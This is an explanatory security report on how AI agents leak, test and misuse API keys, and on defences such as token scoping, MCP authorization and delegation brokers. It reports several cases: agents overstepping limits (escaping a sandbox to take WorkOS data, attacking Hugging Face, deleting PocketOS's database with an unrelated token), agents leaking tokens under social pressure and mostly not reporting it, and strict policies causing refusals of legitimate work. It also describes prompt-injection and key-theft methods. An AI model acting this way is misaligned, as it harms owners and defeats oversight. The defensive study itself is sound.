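The attack requires control of a service that the victim's agent is already working with, and gaining that control is harder than posting a comment on a public page. But it may let the attacker get around a common defence, a rule that blocks unfamiliar addresses. The rule doesn't stop the service itself from collecting the key, because the agent has to connect to that service for its task.

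### Pressure from a swarm

In November 2026, AE Studio, a software company, tested whether coding agents could be persuaded to disclose a secret token. Its staff gave the agents the token, explicitly told them not to share it, and asked them to repair a broken pricing service. The agents could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to join, an agent had to post its token and run a set-up script.

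According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, agents leaked the token in 15% of 181 trials with this group, or swarm, and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary help forum, they leaked the token in 2% of trials and ran the script in 0%. Running the script is at least as serious as posting the token, because a stranger's script can read any other keys the agent can access.

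In some trials the researchers told the agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of those agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others. This comparison probably comes from the same 181 trials, since the two rates average to the reported 24% if about a third of the trials included the threat. Kirk and Daly cite a similar finding by the security company Irregular, that urgent prompts could push agents on leading models into exploiting vulnerabilities.

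The published counts don't match the published percentages. Fifteen percent of 181 trials is about 27 token handovers, and 24% is about 43 script runs. But TechRadar gives totals of 43 handovers and 117 script runs, which must include trials outside the 181 unless one of the numbers is wrong. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports a separate test of 49 runs in which the researchers did not explicitly mention the forum. Even so, 80% of the agents opened it and 59% signed up. Three posted the token and five ran the script, which accounts for only a little of the difference. Three leaks in 49 runs fit any true rate from about 1% to 17%, so the test is too small to show whether agents that find a forum by themselves are more careful.

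Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 script runs, agents reported 15 without being asked and admitted 109 when asked. Owners could learn of most such leaks by asking the agent at the end of each task whether it shared a credential or ran a stranger's code. This doesn't work if the agent has lost the relevant context, as Okta's had after the reset, so a log of the tool calls is more reliable.

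The 15% is an average over nine very different models:

- from OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol
- from Z.ai, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash
- DeepSeek V4 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5

GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 leaked the most. HeadTopics adds that the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini and Claude, so neither has a complete score.

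TechRadar attributes the pattern to price. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.30 per million input tokens and GPT-6.1-Sol, which never leaked, costs $2, but GLM-5.3 is not much cheaper than GPT-6.1-Sol at $1.40. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, gives more weight to DeepSeek and GLM being open-weights models, whose safeguards work differently. Their developers may also have trained them less against this kind of request. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

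Small open-weights models do not always give in to persuasion. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies agents that another agent tries to recruit into leaking a deployment token, the credential a team uses to release its software. In one episode, the other agent asked Qwen3-32B for the token over 15 rounds. It claimed to be authorised, argued that the security policy was meant for other people, and finally asked the model to spell out the token letter by letter. Qwen refused each time, but while refusing in round 9 it named the file that held the token, which would help anyone who later found a way to read files on that machine. A smaller model, Granite-4.2-8B, never deliberately shared the token under an explicit rule.

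Training may make agents more open to one another. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach goals together. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, organising themselves into teams without being prompted to. That incident gave AE Studio the idea for its experiment. Understanding AI asks whether strangers' agents could trick models trained to cooperate into working against their users. GPT-6.1-Sol's 50 refusals are mildly reassuring, if OpenAI trained that model this way.

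### What the Moltbook posts show

Agents on Moltbook talk with no experimenter involved. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that 27,269 agents wrote there over nine days in January and February 2026. They found 572 matches to patterns typical of API keys, from 101 of the agents (about 0.4%). At least one match had the format of an Anthropic key.

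A match shows only that a string looks like a key. The string may be a placeholder from a tutorial, something a model made up in the right format, or a real key that its owner had already revoked. The 572 matches may also contain far fewer than 572 different strings, because about half of all comments on the site were exact copies of other text. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing any of the strings, which would have meant using other people's keys. A match also doesn't show that anybody asked for the key, so the scan can't measure how often persuasion works.

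The search also misses real disclosures, because it covers only public posts and comments and, like any search based on format rules, can miss passwords. The exposed Moltbook database is better evidence that agents share real keys, because its private messages contained working ones.

Zhang and colleagues also classified agents' replies to posts that looked like attacks. They counted 7.5% as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, while 17.0% treated the post as an interesting topic for discussion. They classified the replies by keyword, which they acknowledge can overcount or undercount. An agent that agreed in its reply also may not have done what the post asked.

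They conclude that social engineering, meaning manipulation through conversation, far outperforms prompt injection. Their evidence is that social engineering posts were more common (31.9% of attacks against 3.7%) and scored highly, but neither measure shows how many keys agents disclosed. The scores are also poor evidence that agents were convinced, because another popular post explained how to cheat the site's vote counter.

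### Whether to trust a model with a secret

Many owners leave a key where the agent can read it and tell the agent to keep it secret. It is reasonable to expect this to work, because developers train their models to put an owner's instructions above text from strangers. The harness sends a key out only when the model writes it or makes a tool call that sends it, so a model that follows its owner's rule should not leak the key. Some of the evidence supports this. Agents on AE Studio's ordinary forum almost always kept the token secret, and Okta's Claude agents refused many of the testers' requests.

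Two of the attacks succeeded without asking the model to defy its owner. In the Telegram test, the orders came from the owner's account, so a rule to obey the owner helped the thief. A model can also send a key without treating that as disclosure, as when it posts a screenshot or follows a recovery step in an error message. The secrecy rule is still in the context, but nothing connects it to the action. AE Studio's results are more damaging to the argument, because agents gave up the token in 15% of trials even though the instruction was explicit and the request was open.

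Stricter instructions stop more attacks but also lead agents to refuse more legitimate work. Fu and colleagues ran all ten of their attacks against agents that had a general warning about unsafe instructions in tool output, and the attacks succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed policy that restricted reading secrets, sending data out and several other actions cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. Under that policy, Sonnet 4.5 completed only 60.7% of a set of legitimate requests, and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%. Fu and colleagues chose requests that resembled the attacks, so the loss in normal work would be smaller, but an owner whose agent refuses real work will be tempted to remove the policy.

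Defenders of the argument reply that newer models resist far better. GPT-6.1-Sol's clean record is the best result in any of these experiments, and Fu and colleagues' models are older than the newest ones AE Studio tested, so their 94% is a poor guide to a model released in late 2026. But DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 are also recent, so a late release date doesn't guarantee resistance.

The swarm also asked for the token openly, and open requests are the easiest to refuse. In the *CARI* study, Codex and Claude Code blocked three other attacks in nearly all trials until the researchers replaced the suspicious commands with ordinary diagnostic language. The same attacks then succeeded in 33% to 73% of trials. A model that refuses an open demand for its token might still send it when the request is presented as part of a repair.

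A model that refuses in all 50 trials could also still have a leak rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. If it leaks with a fixed probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of 50 trials without a leak is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.058. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of getting the token within 12 attempts. For any number of trials without a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is roughly 3 divided by that number. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 trials without a leak.

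Even a 1% chance of a leak per attempt is high if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one leak in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, sending 100 is worthwhile for the attacker, and the agent's owner may never see the refusals.

Real attempts are not fully independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one wording and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries different wordings does about as well as the calculation for independent attempts suggests. If a model becomes more likely to refuse after several attempts, the odds of success fall within that conversation, but an attacker who can start a new conversation avoids this.

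An attacker who doesn't care whose key they get can also make one attempt on each of 100 agents, for example by planting instructions on a page they all read. Each owner then faces a 1% risk, but the attacker still has a 63% chance of getting at least one key.

Telling an agent to keep a key secret takes almost no effort and lowers the leak rate, so it is worth doing. That instruction is enough protection if a leaked key would do little damage and strangers rarely reach the agent. Even a 1% leak rate is too high for an agent that holds the key to a production database and reads email or web pages all day. Kirk and Daly and de Lucena both advise keeping such keys out of the agent's reach.

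## Testing whether a key works

Some attackers who approach an agent already have a key and only want to know whether it still works. Testing a key takes one request to its service, which accepts or rejects the key. The request doesn't need to change anything and can just ask which account the key belongs to. Although this looks like a harmless check, it uses the key.

### Why a test is a use

The service treats a test request as coming from the key's owner and normally records it under their account. An owner who later reads the log may find a request they never made and have no sure way to tell whether a thief, a researcher or their own agent sent it. If the test is a short call to an AI model, the owner also pays a tiny amount for it.

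The result of a test request is worth far more to a thief than the request costs the key's owner. Only about one in six of the credentials that GitGuardian found in published Claude Code settings files still worked. At that rate, a thief with 1,000 such strings would have roughly 170 working ones to keep or sell, but could not identify them by reading alone. Even a refusal can help the thief, because OAuth specifies different error codes for an invalid token and a valid one that lacks permission.

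In the month-long campaign that Amazon disrupted in November, the operators told their agents in one set of instructions to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach, according to Cybernews.

### One request, three keys

An agent checking whether a cloud service key works would send the same request to the same address in all three of these cases, with only the key changed. In the first, the key belongs to the user, who wants to know why a program has stopped running. In the second, the agent found the key in a stranger's public repository, and the user is curious whether it works. In the third, someone the user doesn't know emails the key and asks the agent to try it "for verification".

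| Key | Did the owner agree to the test? | Who learns the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | Yes | The user, who owns it |
| From a public repository | No | The user, who doesn't own it |
| From a stranger's email | The agent can't know | The stranger |

The user can't authorise a test of the repository key, because they can give permission only for their own accounts. The owner probably published the key by mistake and hasn't invited anyone to try it.

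The emailed key may be stolen, in which case the agent tests it for the thief and the service's log shows the agent's network address instead of the thief's. A stranger who owns the key has little reason to involve someone else's agent, since they could send the request themselves. The key could also be a canary credential, planted so that the stranger learns the address of whoever tries it.

The agent may be unable to tell these cases apart, because a key is usually a string with no owner's name in it. The service could identify the account, but only by answering the request, after the agent has already run the test. Everything else the agent knows about the key comes from the text around it, which anyone can write. A thief can paste in a stolen key and call it "my key", and a user may mistakenly believe that a former colleague's key is their own. A better model would catch more suspicious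 requests, but no model can work out who owns a key if that information is missing from its context.

The harness has a record of which keys the user set up for the agent, so it could let the agent test only those keys, only at each key's own address, and report the result only to the user. This rule would block some honest requests, such as one to check a new key the user has just pasted into the chat, but the user can test that key without an agent and is better off keeping it out of the context. The rule would also stop a stranger from stealing the user's key by asking the agent to "verify" it at an address the stranger supplies.

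### How thieves test stolen keys

Thieves can test stolen keys with a script instead of somebody else's agent. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, published in September 2026 by a security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr, describes what thieves did with keys from a small fleet of decoy servers. The researcher had put files on the servers that seemed to contain real AWS credentials. All of the credentials were canaries, and an outside service raised an alert whenever anyone used one.

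The thief's script checked a list of places where developers keep keys, including the settings files of Claude, Cursor and the coding tool Aider. It disguised its requests as those of AI companies' web crawlers. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials from one decoy. Within ten seconds, it began sending 19 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, all for the cheapest model on offer. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels tried one stolen credential in the same way, also ten seconds after getting it. AWS refused all 20 requests because the stolen credentials were canaries with no permissions.

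hrbrmstr suggests three reasons for choosing the cheapest model. The thief may have been checking the keys before selling them, may have wanted cheap model use in bulk, or may have been finding out what else the keys allowed. The refused requests would look the same in each case, so the logs can't settle it.

A separate group of thieves sent 34 requests in one second, asking how much email the account could send and how its text messaging was set up. AWS refused everything except a request for the key's identity, which it answers for any valid key, even if the owner has denied that key every permission. Restricting a key therefore limits what a thief can do with it but doesn't stop the thief from learning that it works.

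The ten-second figure comes from one script, observed on two occasions. hrbrmstr couldn't tell whether one person ran all the machines, and the Brussels machine never appeared in the decoys' own logs, so part of that theft went unobserved. CyberDesserts (2026) found similar but slower behaviour in another small study, *Compromised in 90 seconds*. It watched six independent operators over five days in May and saw most of the stolen AWS keys tested within a minute and a half.

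Both studies timed thieves who already had the key. A published key takes slightly longer to be tried, because a thief must first find it. In an experiment published by the training organisation SANS, thieves began testing keys posted on GitHub within minutes, but did not try keys hidden in the code of an online shop for days. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that leaked cloud keys were tried after 17 minutes on average.

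### The ARTEX intrusion

Testing a stolen credential can itself be a break-in. ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Its developer published it in July 2026, and criminals were using it within weeks. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which a program uses to sign in as itself rather than on behalf of a person. Signing in with such a secret shows that it works and also puts the attacker inside the organisation's cloud account.

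Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* gives more detail on the intrusion in which an agent went from a GitHub search to a company's Azure Key Vault in five minutes. The agent's first batch of requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent had corrected the version and succeeded with the same secrets. A simple key-testing script might have treated the secrets as invalid after the first error.

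Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five minutes describe one observed case, not an average. Sources disagree on the software involved. Help Net Security says the intrusion was part of a campaign built on ARTEX, whereas Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed this case to agentic software in general. Microsoft says that ARTEX users searched GitHub for secrets, which agents then used, so the method is the same whether or not this case involved ARTEX.

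Testing leaked secrets works much better than testing guesses. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a run in which Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried guessed passwords on Microsoft 365 accounts. The run produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute, and Microsoft saw no successful ones, according to Cybersecurity360. The group got its privileged access in other intrusions.

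#### An agent that found the keys and stopped

GitGuardian's test with nine planted credentials shows how an agent may behave between finding a key and using it. The researchers hid the credentials in a repository's settings files, older versions of the code and side branches, then ran a version of ARTEX with no built-in secret scanner on it. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, and others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

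Help Net Security, which published GitGuardian's account, says the agent found eight of the secrets in every run in which it investigated. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt never mentioned credentials. It also recovered an AWS key that the researchers had deleted in the next commit. The model declined to use the keys, so the experiment does not show what a more willing model would have done with them.

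GitGuardian doesn't name the model, and attackers can choose a different one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the attackers' installations that researchers have examined. Two reasons are the models' low cost and their lack of observable guardrails when the operator presents the work as penetration testing. A model's refusal protects keys better when the agent belongs to an honest user, because an outsider who manipulates that agent usually can't replace its model.

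### Credentials an agent was not given

An agent can also use a credential it finds while pursuing another goal, without anyone asking it to. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes such an accident at WorkOS, which sells tools to software developers. A security researcher was running ARTEX on a benchmark when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and got into an internal WorkOS sales application. The application accepted a predictable credential meant only for programmers working on their own machines, which is probably how the agent got in. The agent took customer data, and WorkOS was slow to notice. The researcher came forward and deleted the data.

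An agent may know that it lacks permission and proceed anyway. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, one of OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face refused to delete or reboot the company's machines because of "huge ethical risks" but continued to use its compromised access. Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment, then did so because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. So an agent that could always tell apart the three keys in the thought experiment might still test the wrong one.

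### Canary credentials as an alarm

The software company Atlassian says most intruders search for passwords and other credentials as soon as they get in, then try them on other services. An owner can therefore plant a canary credential and wait for an intruder to try it. Companies had been planting canaries in their own systems for years before Dragos used them to trace stolen prompts.

To set up a canary key, an owner creates a real key at a service that logs every request, denies it all permissions and sets an alert for any use. The owner then leaves the key where a thief would look but no working program would. In hrbrmstr's study, the canaries belonged to a role with a tempting name that suggested old owner-level access, and a single policy denied the role all permissions. The log recorded the time, the machine's address and what the thief tried to do. It identified the key's role but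 not the thief, who may have rented the machine. An owner who plants a different canary in each file can also tell which file the thief read.

If a thief can't recognise canaries and tries a batch of keys in random order, the chance of tripping a canary before finding a working key is *c*/(*c* + *w*), where *c* is the number of canaries and *w* is the number of working keys. This is because each canary and working key is equally likely to be tried before the others, and dead keys neither help the thief nor set off an alarm. The chance is 50% with one canary and one working key, and 75% with three canaries and one working key. A thief who tests the whole batch will set off the alarm, though perhaps after finding a working key.

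Current attack agents "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as reported by Help Net Security. *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes a further benefit of planting canary credentials. Attackers who learn that an organisation does this become nervous, perhaps enough to leave its real credentials alone.

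Canaries have limits:

- As in the Dragos experiment, a thief who never tries a canary leaves no trace.
- Some thieves can recognise one. The scanner TruffleHog can identify certain widely used AWS canaries from the key itself, without sending it anywhere, and a thief can run the same check.
- The alarm may come late. hrbrmstr argues that a test after ten seconds brings the alert before the attacker has finished, but AWS's audit log usually takes a few minutes to show a request. In a five-minute intrusion, an alert after three minutes leaves two in which to respond.
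- Attackers may become more careful. In November 2026, Google's researchers expected stealthier, fully autonomous attacks to begin within three to six months, according to Help Net Security.

If the owner's coding assistant tests every key it finds in a project, a canary in that project will also reveal this without risk to a real account.

### When a scanner may test a key

Programs that search for leaked secrets can make it much easier to decide which alerts to handle first by testing which keys still work. When GitHub went through about 20,000 alerts about secrets in its own code, roughly 18,000 came from five repositories, and all of the secrets behind those alerts were inactive. Many were test data or fakes made to look real.

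A company that scans its own code may test its own keys, since it owns them and receives the results. Microsoft's *Hunting Living Secrets* describes a scanner that marks each alert "Active" if the secret still works and "Unknown" if the scanner couldn't verify it. "Unknown" is a sensible label because a failed test doesn't prove that a key no longer works. In the five-minute intrusion, requests with valid secrets failed because of a version number.

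Testing other people's keys is harder to justify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* reports that Truffle Security found 64,024 different AWS key pairs in public places. The company tested the 10,616 for which it had complete credentials, and 88% worked, including hundreds with full administrator rights. That share may not hold for the other 53,408. The company also used the keys to read each account's budgets, its spending in the previous month and each key's permissions. It published no keys and is notifying every owner it could identify.

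The best argument for such tests is that a researcher often can't warn the owner without one. An AWS key copied from one dataset to another may not show who owns it, but the identity request can return the account number. This justifies making one request that changes nothing and then warning the owner. It less clearly justifies reading the account's spending, though that helps show how much damage a thief could do. Where the repository identifies the owner, a test adds little. Apiiro, for example, warned an organisation about a live key without trying any of the secrets it found.

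The service that issued a key can check it against its own records, so nobody else has to try it. Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026) notes that some providers automatically revoke keys that GitHub reports as exposed. Microsoft and GitGuardian advise owners to revoke or replace any secret that has appeared in a public repository, without waiting to confirm abuse. An agent that finds a stranger's key in a public repository can therefore leave it untested and tell its user to report it to the owner or the provider.

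## Limiting what a key can do

Someone who steals a working API key can do whatever the key allows, which the owner can usually restrict to some extent when creating it. What a key allows is commonly called its scope. Scope covers several separate limits, and a key can have a strict limit of one kind and none of another.

| Limit | What it restricts | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The operations the key permits | A key for reading invoices also issues refunds |
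| Resources | The projects, files or accounts it reaches | A key for one project opens all of them |
| Audience | The service that will accept it | A server that receives the key can use it at other services |
| User | The person whose rights it carries | An agent that serves a whole team acts with the administrator's rights |
| Volume | How much it can spend or process | A thief runs up charges for weeks, as in the METR case |
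| Caller | The program that may present it | Anyone who copies the key can use it |

The principle of least privilege, which goes back to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, is that a program should have only the rights its task needs. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a strict version for agents, in which an agent can't do more than somebody explicitly allowed even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. Meeting this standard requires limits enforced by the harness, the service or other ordinary software, because an instruction to the model can't guarantee it.

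### Two GitHub tokens for one job

Suppose an agent has to comment on issues in one private repository, and its owner belongs to two GitHub organisations (shared accounts that own repositories). The owner can create two kinds of personal access token. The older kind, called "classic", can access all the owner's personal repositories and every repository the owner can access in both organisations, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*.

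Classic tokens have scopes, but none covers only issues. For a private repository, the owner has to choose the "repo" scope. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes it as full access to repositories, including code, collaborators and webhooks (messages that GitHub sends to a chosen address when something happens in a repository). The scope also covers some organisation settings, such as team memberships.

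With a fine-grained token, the owner picks one organisation, the one repository within it, and permission to read and write issues.

| What a thief might try | Classic token with "repo" scope | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on issues in the chosen repository | Yes | Yes |
| Read private code | In every repository the owner can read | No |
| Change code | In every repository the owner can change | No |
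| Add a collaborator or a webhook | Wherever the owner could | No |
| Reach the second organisation's private data | Yes | No |
| Delete a whole repository | No, this needs a separate scope | No |
| Read public repositories | Yes | Yes |

The classic token has no deletion right, but a thief could still use it to overwrite the code on any branch the owner hasn't protected.

A thief with the fine-grained token can still read every issue in a private repository, including any that may describe unfixed security flaws. The thief can also post comments in the owner's name, since a personal token always acts for the person who created it, and another agent working on the repository might take such a comment as an instruction. Neither this token nor the classic one has its own cap on the number of comments, and GitHub will accept either from anyone who holds it. The fine-grained token therefore restricts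 actions and resources tightly, but it is no better than the classic one at restricting user, volume or caller. For work on behalf of an organisation, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, which can act under its own identity.

### The token that deleted a database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an API token that would let it do this, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and deleted the volume in nine seconds.

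Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's API treated the request like one from any other program with a valid token.

Nobody attacked PocketOS or gave the agent that token. The agent could use it because it ran under an account that could read the file. Rights that a program has merely because of where it runs are called ambient authority, and owners tend to overlook them because no list shows them. The agent's settings would have named the tools Crane had set up for it, but the agent also had the rights of every working key on the disk.

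#### Which limit was missing

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that it could do anything else. Crane argues that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every one was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab disagrees in part, because Railway had four levels of access: the whole account, one workspace, one project (which the user could narrow to one environment), and OAuth with permissions that a user grants to an outside application. The PocketOS token had account-level access, the broadest. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

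Limiting the key to fewer resources would probably not have saved the database. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* describes testing Railway's token creation and finding that none of the levels it offered limited actions. A project token could do anything within its environment. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, as seems likely, even the narrowest suitable token had to work in production. Without a limit on actions, which Railway didn't offer for that kind of token, it could also have deleted production volumes.

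When asked afterwards to explain the deletion, the agent quoted one of its written rules, which prohibited destructive git commands unless the user requested them, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. The rule covers only git commands, and the deletion was a web request to Railway, so the agent could have followed the rule exactly and still deleted the database.

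PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent the Saturday without records of recent bookings. Railway then recovered the data, which Crane announced on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's dashboard had always held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API carried them out immediately. The API now waits 48 hours too.

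Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server instead of a stored token. The server issues short-lived tokens for the workspaces and projects the user selects, and offers a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits the actions available through the server, but an agent can still misuse a tool it has been given, and the server does not protect an old token left in a file. Abdelwahab's claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

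### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions for them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that also held the billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

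An agent that obeys a prompt injection is in the same position as the compiler. In the GitHub example, a stranger who can't post in the private repository might get the agent to do it by planting text on a web page the agent reads. GitHub then receives a valid token from the right program and can't tell whose instructions the agent is following. Strict limits on what the key can do reduce what the stranger can obtain, but they can't stop the agent from misusing the actions it needs for its job.

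MCP servers can also be confused deputies when they stand between many agents and one outside service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on such a server:

1. The server uses a single fixed identity at the outside service, whichever harness is calling.
2. A user approves that identity once, and the outside service leaves a cookie in the user's browser so that it needn't ask again.
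3. An attacker registers a new program with the MCP server and sends the user a link.
4. The user clicks. The outside service sees the cookie and skips the approval page.
5. The MCP server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can now act as the user.

The user's approval was for a different program, so the protocol requires such a server to ask for consent separately for each program that connects through it, before passing the user on.

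### What MCP requires of a token

The current authorization rules date from 28 July 2026. They are optional, and they don't apply to servers that the harness runs on the user's own machine and talks to directly. For a remote server that does adopt them, they work like this:

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The server answers with error 401, says where its authorization server is, and should name the scopes that the request needs.
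2. The harness asks the authorization server for a token. It must name the MCP server it wants to use, by web address, in a field called "resource".
3. The user approves, and the authorization server issues a token, which should be short-lived.
4. The harness attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it in particular, and reject any other.
5. If a later request needs more rights, the server should answer with error 403 and list the missing scopes. The harness can then ask the user for a new token.

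Steps 2 and 4 together supply the audience limit, so a malicious MCP server that receives a user's token can't use it at another MCP server that follows the rules. The harness must send the "resource" field even to an authorization server that ignores it, but according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the protection applies only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". WorkOS (2026) adds that developers still widely omit both the field, which the protocol has required since June 2025, and the server's check.

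The protocol also bans an MCP server from forwarding the token it received to another service such as GitHub. Forwarding would be simpler because the harness would need only one token, but GitHub's log could then attribute the MCP server's requests to somebody else, and a thief with a stolen token could use the server as a relay. Callers could also bypass the MCP server's limits, such as a cap on requests, by taking the same token straight to GitHub.

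The rules on actions are looser. A harness should request only the scopes it needs, but if the server doesn't specify any, the harness requests every scope the server lists. The protocol's guidance is therefore that servers should not list all their scopes. When the harness requests more scopes in step 5, it should include all the earlier ones so that the user doesn't lose permissions they have already granted. As a result, a token's rights tend to grow over a long session, and nothing in the process reduces them.

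The July revision also limits automatic registration to older systems. That method was the most common source of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found in OAuth servers. The preferred method is for a program to identify itself by a web address where it publishes its details.

### Token exchange and tokens tied to one caller

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, but the MCP rules barely cover which rights they should pass on with the work. If the main agent copies its token to a helper, the helper gets all of the main agent's rights.

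Token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, lets a program send a token it holds to an authorization server and get a different one back. The new token can have fewer scopes and a different audience, and can record both the user and the program acting for them. Suppose an assistant with a token for Alice's calendar and expense account wants a helper to file a receipt. It can exchange its token for one that covers only the expense account and names the helper as acting for Alice. A thief who steals the helper's token can't open the calendar, and the expense system's log records which agent made each claim. The standard doesn't require programs to request narrower tokens.

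The helper's token is probably still a bearer token. OAuth has two ways to tie a token to its caller, and both rely on a private key that the caller never sends. With mutual TLS, the caller proves that it holds the private key when it opens the encrypted connection, and the service checks that the token belongs to that key. With DPoP (short for "demonstrating proof of possession"), the caller signs a small statement containing the address and time of each request. The token carries a fingerprint of the matching public key, so the service can check that the signature was made with the right private key.

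A caller-bound token would make leaks through prompts and logs much less dangerous. If a debug line prints the token into the context, anyone who reads it there can't use it without the private key. Binding helps much less if the private key is stored beside the token, since malware that takes one will take both. It doesn't help at all against a confused deputy, because the agent making the bad request is the rightful caller and signs it correctly. MCP's rules don't require caller-bound tokens. Harnesses send ordinary bearer tokens, and a thief can replay a stolen one at the server it was issued for.

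### A test of rights that narrow at each handover

Dantuluri and Sundi combined these techniques in a small program, which they call a broker, and attacked it. The broker issues its own tokens to agents and decides which of their tool calls go through, unlike brokers that hold somebody else's key so that the agent can't read it.

The first token carries the rights a person has granted. When an agent hands a subtask to a helper, it sends its token to the broker and requests one for the helper. The broker issues a token that has only the rights for the subtask, works only for that helper and expires soon. A handover can't add rights, so *R*₀ ⊇ *R*₁ ⊇ *R*₂, where *R*₀ is what the person granted and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rights after one and two handovers. The broker signs every token with a secret that no agent has, so an agent can't edit its own limits. At each tool call, the broker checks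 the signature, the caller, the limits and whether anyone has revoked the token or one that it came from, without using a language model. The whole program is about 160 lines of Python.

The broker was compared with a set-up modelled on common practice, in which the main agent passes one broad bearer token to every helper and the language model itself decides what is allowed. Both faced four attacks: steering an agent into misusing its rights, replaying a stolen token, getting an agent to claim extra rights, and taking over a helper. All four worked against the ordinary set-up, and none worked against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

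In a further 2,000 simulated handovers, a hijacked helper could perform all 8,100 possible actions with the broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so the checks would not noticeably slow an agent whose model takes a second to answer.

The design is sound, but the test results are less impressive than they look. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the simulated environment and of the tasks, so the contrast between 8,100 and 1.5 mostly reflects those choices. The rejection of forged tokens was also predictable, since they would have got through only if the signature check had a bug. The tests used no live model, and nobody has yet connected the broker to a real agent framework. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they haven't released the code.

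The broker blocks misuse only outside the subtask, so an agent that may post comments can still post one that an attacker dictated. Somebody also has to decide which rights a subtask needs. In the simulation, the scenario specified them, but in real use the agent handing over the work would often decide. An attacker who controls that agent could pass on all of its rights, though never more than it has. The broker also depends on identifying callers correctly. When the researchers let an attacker pose as the rightful helper, the stolen token worked, as they had expected.

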